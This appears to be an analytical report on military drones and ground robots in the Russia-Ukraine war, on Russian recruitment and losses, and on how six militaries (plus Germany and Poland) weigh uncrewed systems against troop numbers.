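Russia also uses supply robots, and Ukraine targets them. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports a Ukrainian claim that these losses have forced Russia to send troops and armour on supply runs again. The figure of over 4,000 is doubtful, since the General Staff's own tally for the entire war is 3,213. But the effect is plausible, and Ukraine also risks having to use people to carry supplies if it runs out of robots.

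### Robots in combat

Ukraine's Third Army Corps reported that in late 2025 a single robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days with no soldier there. According to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026), the robot needed reloading and maintenance every 48 hours, which comes to about 22 times over the 45 days.

Attacking without soldiers is harder. In one such assault, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines and Russian drones defeated them, according to *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026). Fedorov, who has left the defence ministry, now runs a project called Army of Robots. He wants to take a Russian position without infantry within a year, *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (YAC News, 2026) reported in September.

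A much bigger test was Operation Vivaldi, the Third Army Corps's counteroffensive near the town of Lyman from March to October 2026. *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026) reports that the corps pushed back a larger, dug-in Russian force and reversed 18 months of Russian gains in northern Donetsk. It puts the area regained at about 88 square kilometres (34 square miles), while the corps claims 277.

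*Armored assaults aren't dead* (Axe, 2026) describes how robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but soldiers then had to ride in and hold the ground. The Cipher Brief's *How Ukraine's Ground Robots Are Changing the Battlefield* (2026) also describes the robots as clearing the way for infantry. Christopher Tuck of King's College London told Reuters that the Vivaldi attack was a local success, not a decisive change in the war. It is still good evidence that an outnumbered army can attack with the help of machines, though infantry had to finish the attack.

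### Russia's recruits and losses

Russia has drones as well, but it has relied much more on adding people. Its force in and around Ukraine grew to about 700,000, several times the size of the one that invaded in 2022. Whisler and Kofman (2026), in *A Return to Mass*, find that this growth largely stopped after mid-2024. A simple balance shows why:

**Change in the force = recruits − irrecoverable losses**

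In 2025 Russia recruited about 35,000 people a month and suffered a similar number of irrecoverable losses, meaning soldiers killed or too badly wounded to return.

In 2026 recruitment fell even though Russia paid more for each recruit. *Russian recruitment slows in November, but costs remain high* (Kluge, 2026) uses regional budgets to estimate that 327,000 people signed contracts from January to November, or about 29,700 a month. This was 12% fewer than in the same months of 2025. The average regional signing bonus rose by 31% over the year.

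Meanwhile, estimates of Russian deaths have risen. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) reports that records hackers obtained from Rosstat, Russia's state statistics agency, show at least 490,000 registered military deaths by the end of September 2026. Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026) gives a higher total because it includes missing soldiers, many of whom are probably dead. So about as many Russians have died as Russia has deployed at any one time.

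Charter 97's opinion column *Армия Путина тает на глазах* (2026) compares Russia's monthly troop losses with its recruitment. It takes a figure of about 30,000 deaths a month from Mediazona's work and adds 5,000 to 10,000 for deserters and soldiers discharged because of wounds, illness or age. With roughly 30,000 recruits a month, the army would shrink by 5,000 to 10,000 soldiers a month, or 50,000 to 100,000 in ten months. The estimate of deaths is based on data, but the figure for desertions and discharges is the columnist's guess.

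November may have been worse. In *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*, Smart and Pfarrer (2026) report that Ukraine's General Staff claimed 68,104 Russians were killed or seriously wounded. Kluge's estimate of recruits was 30,200. The difference between these figures overstates how much the Russian force shrank, because the casualty figure is an enemy's claim and some of the wounded will return to service. Still, these sources all suggest that the force is getting smaller, as Whisler and Kofman had expected it would if casualties kept rising. Vladimir Putin could reverse this with another mobilisation like that of autumn 2022, which called up 300,000 reservists.

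Russia also had to find people for its own drones. In 2025 it formed new drone regiments and dozens of smaller units, which often attracted pilots from elsewhere in the army and left infantry and tank formations without their expertise. Rubicon, the best-known of the new formations, improved results on the battlefield. But even with 35,000 recruits a month, Russia was short of people with the right skills.

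### Diminishing returns

Whisler and Kofman's main finding is that each addition to the Russian force achieved less than the one before. By the end of 2023 Russia had more than 800 infantry and tank battalions in and around Ukraine, about four times as many as at the start, but its attacks became smaller. In 2024 Russian infantry often attacked in groups of six to eight, and in 2025 commanders split platoons into ones and twos, because drones, mines and artillery made anything larger easy to find and hit. The objective of a brigade of several thousand might be one ravine or a couple of villages, and the brigade might be able to use only a tiny fraction of its troops at a time.

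Russia took modestly more ground in 2025 than in 2024, with heavier losses. Its net gain in November 2026 was under 20 square kilometres, according to an Institute for the Study of War assessment that Smart and Pfarrer cite.

Whisler and Kofman blame Russian commanders as well as drones. They argue that a steady supply of replacements made the commanders complacent, so they kept sending poorly prepared troops into attacks with heavy losses and never gave their units time to recover. A better-trained army of the same size might have achieved more.

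Even if additional troops bring diminishing returns, they still bring some. Russia invaded with too little infantry in 2022, and the 300,000 reservists were vital in stabilising its line after Ukraine's breakthrough in the Kharkiv region. In early 2026, when some Russian formations ran short of infantry fit for assaults, advances stalled and Ukraine retook ground. Whisler and Kofman caution that even with its drones, Ukraine needed "a very large mobilized infantry force" to succeed and made heavy use of mines and artillery.

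### Does infantry still decide?

Some analysts think troop numbers have lost their importance. According to RUSI's *Where do Ukraine and Russia stand on the battlefield* (2026), one argued on French television that Ukraine now tries to keep people out of a five-kilometre "kill zone", that this will favour Ukraine over time, and that "manpower is now no longer the critical factor". Russia's small gains since then fit that view.

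David Kirichenko, writing for the Atlantic Council, disagrees. When small groups of Russians slip past Ukrainian positions into a town, soldiers have to find them, clear the buildings and hold the area. Reuters reports that ground robots have the same trouble with trenches and buildings that Watling describes. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, accepts that robots already take people off the front line and reduce casualties, but says they cannot yet replace humans at scale.

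The thin Ukrainian line supports Kirichenko's argument. Ukraine has so few infantry per kilometre that small Russian groups on foot or on motorcycles have got miles behind the front. Drones kill many of them, but more infantry on the line would have stopped more of them before they got through.

A second essay from the Hoover Institution makes a broader case for soldiers, arguing that destroying an enemy is different from controlling land and the people who live there, and that control takes troops. This is hard to rebut, and Vivaldi bears it out. The essay also argues that AI is unlikely to match the judgment of experienced soldiers, citing the rise of piloted FPV drones. That argument is weaker now that software can steer a drone through its final approach. The essay's last point, that national will decides wars, may be true but does little to show how many soldiers an army needs.

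The two sides are partly answering different questions. The French television analyst was asking whether Russia's extra soldiers will win the war, which they haven't done so far. Kirichenko is asking about Ukraine, which can't do without infantry. Both answers can be right, because an attacker can have more soldiers than it can use while a defender has fewer than it needs.

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, has long argued that results in battle depend less on new weapons than on how armies respond to them. In *Military Power* (2004), he described methods that armies developed during the First World War to survive modern firepower. Soldiers spread out, use cover and move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy's heads down. Defenders build positions in depth and hold troops in reserve. He argued that armies that master these methods survive weapons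 that devastate other armies. In *Back in the Trenches*, a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs, he argued that weapons alone could not explain the results in Ukraine, because some offensives had broken through and others had failed with similar weapons on the battlefield.

Biddle wrote that essay before small drones caused most of the casualties. Events since then partly support him. Both armies have responded to drones by spreading out and hiding, as he would predict. But Russian infantry are now so spread out that they can rarely gather enough troops to exploit a gap, and tactics have not yet solved that problem.

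### Why the effect of drones is hard to isolate

As drones multiplied, Ukraine laid minefields and prepared defences, Western aid arrived, Russia largely replaced armoured attacks with infantry ones, and the quality of Russian troops declined. Any of these changes could have raised Russian losses or slowed Russian advances, and there is no similar front without drones for comparison. Ukraine also turned to drones partly because it was short of infantry, so its thin front line is both a cause and a result of its drone use.

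Comparing Ukrainian units doesn't solve this problem. The brigades best known for drones and robots also tend to have better training, better leadership and more volunteers, as Kevliuk and colleagues show, so they would probably lose fewer soldiers anyway. Russian drones further complicate the calculation because they cause many of the casualties that Ukraine has to replace and are the reason supply runs need robots.

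## How six militaries plan for machines and troop numbers

Countries at peace, unlike Ukraine, can choose their mix of people and machines in advance. All six militaries in the table are buying uncrewed systems, but most of their governments still want at least as many soldiers as before. South Korea is the main exception, because it plans to replace most of its border guards with machines.

| Military | Recent headcount | What the government wants |
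|---|---|---|
| US Army (active) | 485,000 authorised in 2022, 442,300 in 2025, 454,000 in 2026 | 469,000 in 2027 |
| British Army (regular) | About 71,000 trained soldiers in 2025 | 73,000, then 76,000 |
| South Korean forces | 563,000 in 2019, 450,000 in 2025 | 500,000 on paper, but planners expect fewer |
| Japanese forces | About 220,000 in 2025 | About 247,000 |
| Taiwanese volunteers | Up by more than 5,000 in the year to June 2026 | More volunteers, plus longer conscription |
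| Chinese forces | About 2 million since a cut announced in 2015 | No announced change |

### United States

The US Army missed its recruiting goals by about 15,000 people in 2022 and about 10,000 in 2023. Congress then lowered the Army's authorised end strength, the number of people it may have in uniform at the end of the fiscal year. The authorised number fell from 485,000 in 2022 to 442,300 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

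Machines don't explain that fall. The Senate Armed Services Committee recommended lower numbers for 2024 because it thought "unreachable" targets would push the services to accept weaker recruits. The Army's 2024 restructuring plan removed about 24,000 posts, most of them already empty.

Some leaders did present robots as the future of the force in those years. Mark Milley, who had recently retired as the top US military officer, predicted in 2024 that up to a third of the US military could be robotic within 10 to 15 years. Army commanders more often talked about sending robots ahead so that no soldier would die in the first contact with an enemy. That would reduce casualties, but soldiers would still follow behind the robots.

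Recruiting then recovered for other reasons. The Army signed up more than 61,500 active-duty soldiers in fiscal 2026 and met its target four months early for the second year in a row (Seck, 2026, *Army meets Reserve, Special Forces recruiting goals for first time*). The Army Reserve met its goal for the first time in ten years (Lacdan, 2026, *Army exceeds recruiting projections, revamps approach, harnesses AI*). The Army's recruiting chief credited promotions and $5,000 payments for recruiters, and the return of an old slogan. AI played a small part through a recruiting chatbot with about 12,000 users. The Navy beat its target of 45,000 recruits, its third successful year in a row (Ceder, 2026, *Navy exceeds recruiting goal with over 45,000 new sailors*).

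The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would add 40,100 active-duty troops and 4,400 reservists, and officials tied the request to "positive recruiting momentum", according to Task & Purpose's *The US military wants to add 44,500 additional troops next year*. By August 2026 the House had passed a bill with the same active-duty numbers, and a Senate committee had approved them. The Army's share is 15,000 active soldiers, mostly for air defence, artillery, cyber operations and defence against drones, so the spread of drones is one reason the Army wants more people.

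Enthusiasm for machines continued after the recruiting shortfall ended. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on the last day of a record recruiting year, but supporters now talk mainly about China, cost and firepower. One version of the staffing argument still applies, even after a few good recruiting years. Savitz (2025), in *The US Navy's Uncrewed Future*, argues that smaller generations of young people, many of them unwilling or unable to serve, will gradually make it harder to crew ships.

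The Army is also converting most of its infantry brigades to a smaller design. Small Wars Journal's *Who Consolidates Gains?* (2026) puts the old brigade at about 4,500 soldiers and the new one at 1,900, with drones and sensors compensating for the smaller number. The Army as a whole is growing, so many of the posts have probably moved elsewhere rather than been replaced by technology. The Army has also been shifting artillery and engineers from brigades up to divisions.

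The essay argues that the new brigade would wear out quickly in close combat and couldn't hold ground it had taken. Its evidence comes largely from Iraq and Afghanistan, where US commanders had plenty of drones and still kept asking for troops. The essay weakens the Afghan case by also saying that none of the troop increases there had a strategic effect. It sets aside the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, which Azerbaijan won with heavy use of drones, as too small to count. Still, Ukraine's Operation Vivaldi supports the objection about holding ground.

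### United Kingdom

Britain has made the most explicit promise to get more out of a small army. The Strategic Defence Review, published in June 2025, kept the regular army at 73,000 and aimed to make it ten times more lethal. It also proposed a "20-40-40" mix for the army: 20% crewed vehicles such as tanks, 40% reusable drones, and 40% shells, missiles and one-way drones.

The British government promised £4 billion for autonomous systems during the current parliament and £1 billion for a network to pass target data quickly from any sensor to any weapon. The Defence Investment Plan that followed includes the drone swarms that Tollast discussed for RUSI.

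Lethality measures what an army can destroy, so an army that became ten times more lethal could stop a larger attack but couldn't garrison ten times as many towns. Britain would also have few soldiers to lose. At Russia's 2025 rate of losses, the whole regular British Army would be gone in just over two months. Britain would not fight as Russia does, and it would have allies, but even a much lower rate would soon leave it short of trained people. Watling's objection that soldiers still have to operate, guard and repair the machines applies here too.

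John Healey, the defence secretary at the time of the review, said he wanted 76,000 regular soldiers in the next parliament, not just 73,000. The review also recommended enlarging the reserves by a fifth when there was money for it.

### South Korea

South Korea's military is shrinking for demographic reasons that better recruiting can't solve. Its forces shrank by 20% in six years, mainly because there were fewer men of enlistment age, according to Reuters' *South Korea's military has shrunk by 20% in six years* (2025). Militarnyi's *South Korea’s Army Shrunk by More Than 100,000 Troops in Six Years* reports that the military disbanded or merged 17 divisions and other large units over that period.

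The decline has also come faster than planners expected. In 2023 the Korea Institute for Defense Analysis predicted that the force would fall to 450,000 in 2033, but it reached that level in 2025. The institute expects fewer than 400,000 troops by 2038 if the system stays the same (Yi, 2026, *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military*).

South Korea's plan for its border with North Korea is the clearest case of a government replacing soldiers with machines. The defence ministry wants to cut the troops at guard posts near the Demilitarized Zone from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040 and use AI surveillance in their place (Stars and Stripes, 2026). That would free 73% of the guards. Defence Minister Ahn Gyu-back said it was "physically impossible" to keep hundreds of thousands of troops lined up along the fence.

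Machines are unusually well suited to guarding a fence in peacetime. The ground is familiar, engineers can lay power and data cables, the main job is to notice movement, and cameras don't have to work in shifts. But if North Korea attacked, soldiers would have to come forward and fight, so some of the people the cameras free may join units held further back.

The ministry's *Defense Innovation 4.0* plan starts with remote control, then tests automation and moves towards full automation. One pilot brigade has tested four-legged robots and an uncrewed ground vehicle alongside soldiers. Hwang (2026) reports in *South Korean Army seeks to adopt AI, robotics in combat support* that the military also wants AI and robots in maintenance, logistics and medical units. Reducing the number of people these units need could matter more than adding robots at the front, because support staff make up so much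 of the total force.

The military is also giving drones to its existing soldiers. The ministry first announced 110,000 drones by 2029, then cut this to about 60,000, with around 11,000 arriving in 2026, according to The Star's *Seoul to boost drone power* (2026). The ministry plans to train 500,000 "drone warriors", about 50,000 more than the military had in uniform in 2025.

President Lee Jae Myung also wants to change conscription. Most conscripts now serve 18 months. He would let them choose between 10 months as ordinary soldiers and 36 months as better-paid noncommissioned officers (NCOs), who rank below commissioned officers. If the yearly intake stayed the same, about 31% of conscripts would have to choose the longer term to keep the average service at 18 months (0.69 × 10 + 0.31 × 36 ≈ 18). Lee Il-woo of the Korea Defense Network, a private defence group, told Yi that applications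 for short-term NCO posts are already low.

The ministry is more cautious than the president. It wants 50,000 skilled NCOs to run advanced weapons and is reluctant to shorten ordinary service. It also plans to raise the share of career personnel in the force from 40% to 63% by 2040. The supply of conscripts would still limit the size of the force. Stars and Stripes cites a forecast that this supply could fall to 100,000 a year by 2045. With each conscript serving 18 months, only about 150,000 would be in uniform at a time.

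### Japan

Japan has the same shortage of young people but no conscription. The number of Japanese aged 18 to 26 has fallen by about 40% since 1994. Japan's military, the Self-Defense Forces, recruited just under 10,000 people in fiscal 2023 against a goal of more than 19,000. By 2025 it had filled about 89% of its posts.

Japan's government is planning a system called SHIELD, which combines uncrewed aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles to defend the coast and outlying islands. It set aside about 100 billion yen for SHIELD in its 2026 budget and wants the system in place by March 2028. Officials describe uncrewed weapons as essential because the military is understaffed and the population is ageing.

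Japan has also begun shifting work from crews to machines. Under its 2022 defence plan, the army will retire its attack and scout helicopters and give most of their work to drones. The navy's newest frigates sail with about 90 people, fewer than half the crew of many older destroyers. The plan also moves about 2,000 posts from the army to the other services and to joint units, but keeps the authorised total at about 247,000. So Japan is using machines partly to cope with vacancies it still hopes to fill.

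### Taiwan

Taiwan is trying to get more people from almost every source it has. In 2024 it extended conscription from four months to one year, but the number of eligible men is due to fall from nearly 98,000 in 2023 to below 80,000 by 2027 (Chung, 2026, *Taiwan military gains 5,000 volunteers, but ‘real problem’ is retention*). The volunteer force grew by more than 5,000 in the year to June 2026, which analysts attribute mainly to higher pay. Reservists now train for 14 days instead of five to seven (Chung, 2026, *Too few troops, too much tech*), and the government wants to add retired servicewomen to the reserve.

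The drone plan that most analysts discuss was originally American. In June 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, said he would turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. He wanted to delay the invasion fleet and "buy time" for other forces to arrive. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adapts the idea for Taiwan's own military.

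The plan has four layers. Long-range drones in the air, on the water and underwater would start attacking about 80 kilometres from the coast. Starting 40 kilometres from the coast, sea mines would slow the landing craft and bunch them together for one-way attack drones to hit. Short-range drones would join the attack over the last five kilometres and on the beaches.

This is sea denial, which means stopping an enemy from using a stretch of water without controlling it yourself. It needs fewer people than holding land because no troops have to be stationed in the strait, and the defender only has to stop ships while they are trying to cross. Under the CNAS plan, drones would attack any ship they found in the area, which reduces the work of choosing targets. A ship also carries its soldiers close together, so one hit can stop hundreds of them before they spread out to fight.

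The losses also build up from one trip to the next. *Hellscape for Taiwan* cites an estimate that the Chinese navy's amphibious ships can land 19,000 troops in one trip, compared with the 156,115 whom the Allies landed on the first day in Normandy. Suppose China sends the same ships back and forth, and drones sink a fraction p of them on each inward crossing. The total number of troops who ever get ashore is:

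**Total landed = 19,000 × (1 − p) / p**

If drones sink 10% of the ships on each crossing, 171,000 troops eventually land. Doubling the loss rate to 20% cuts the total to 76,000, and at 50% it is 19,000. The real numbers would be higher because China also plans to use civilian ships, but those would also be vulnerable. An army advancing on land can keep sending replacements on foot if it loses its trucks, as Russia has done, but an invasion force that loses its ships can't.

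Ukraine's uncrewed boats have sunk large Russian warships in the Black Sea, which is some evidence that drones could help Taiwan against a Chinese invasion fleet. But China's fleet is much bigger and would cross under heavy air cover after bombarding Taiwan. The CNAS plan assumes that Taiwan couldn't stop most of the missiles, so Taiwan's drone crews would have to hide and survive until the fleet came.

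Taiwan would still need soldiers on land. Some Chinese troops would reach the beaches, and others could arrive behind the defenders by parachute or helicopter. The CNAS plan relies on Taiwanese forces on land to defeat them, but it also describes Taiwan's military as chronically short of personnel and undertrained.

Taiwan's preparations are well short of the plan. In August the legislature passed a drone-buying bill that caps spending at NT$240 billion (about $7.6 billion), according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap* (2026). But Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan drone bill dispute leaves NT$240 billion procurement plan in limbo* that the legislature chose the opposition's version over the cabinet's, which left the six-year buying plan uncertain. The reservists' refresher course included only two hours on drones in June, and the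 defence minister said he would review whether that was enough.

### China

China has about 2 million people in uniform and no comparable shortage of recruits, but its leaders have still made uncrewed systems a priority. The government's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as "on the horizon", and Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress in 2022 that China would speed up development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".

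Writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) usually call warfare that relies on AI "intelligentized". They say mechanised armies fought with engines and armour, and "informatised" armies connected their weapons through networks. An intelligentized army would use AI to make sense of the battle, help commanders decide and direct uncrewed weapons. According to the Pentagon's reports on China, the PLA's ideas include using swarms of drones to wear down an enemy. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes Chinese officers who expected combat to become too fast for human decisions, so that people would supervise machines instead of steering them.

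These writers are mainly interested in speed and the quality of decisions. The PLA hasn't fought a major war since 1979, and its own newspapers have complained for years about officers who can't judge a situation or make a sound plan. AI that helps a weak commander would be useful however many soldiers he had. It would also be risky, because inexperienced officers would have to recognise when the software was wrong.

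A possible invasion of Taiwan gives China another reason to use drones and robots. Its ships have room for only 19,000 troops in one trip, so having millions more at home would be little help at first. Drones that fly across the strait don't take up space on a ship, and small robots could give the first troops ashore more firepower. Losses also matter politically, because many Chinese soldiers grew up as only children under the one-child policy.

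China cut its forces by 300,000 after 2015, mostly from the army, while the navy and missile forces grew in importance. The cut came before cheap drones had changed how armies fight, so it isn't evidence that machines replaced the soldiers.

### Germany and Poland

Some European governments are both buying drones and adding soldiers. In October 2025 Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, announced plans to spend €10 billion on drones over the following years. Two months later the German parliament passed a law meant to increase the active force from about 184,000 to about 260,000 by 2035, plus 200,000 reservists. Men turning 18 must now fill in a questionnaire about their fitness and willingness to serve, and parliament can introduce conscription later if too few volunteer. Poland has set up a separate organisation for drone forces and also wants 300,000 troops, up from a little over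 200,000 in 2025.

Germany might want even more soldiers if it had no drones, so its plans don't rule out that drones reduce the need for troops. Fast-growing defence budgets also let these countries add both drones and soldiers, while a country with less money or an older population might have to choose between them. But German planners have watched the war in Ukraine closely, and if they thought drones could do most of a soldier's work, they would have little reason to risk an unpopular return to conscription.

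Some of the new soldiers will go to Lithuania, where Germany is permanently stationing a brigade of about 4,800. The brigade is meant to be in place before a war starts so that an attack on Lithuania would also be an attack on German troops, and German drones stored there would not have the same effect.
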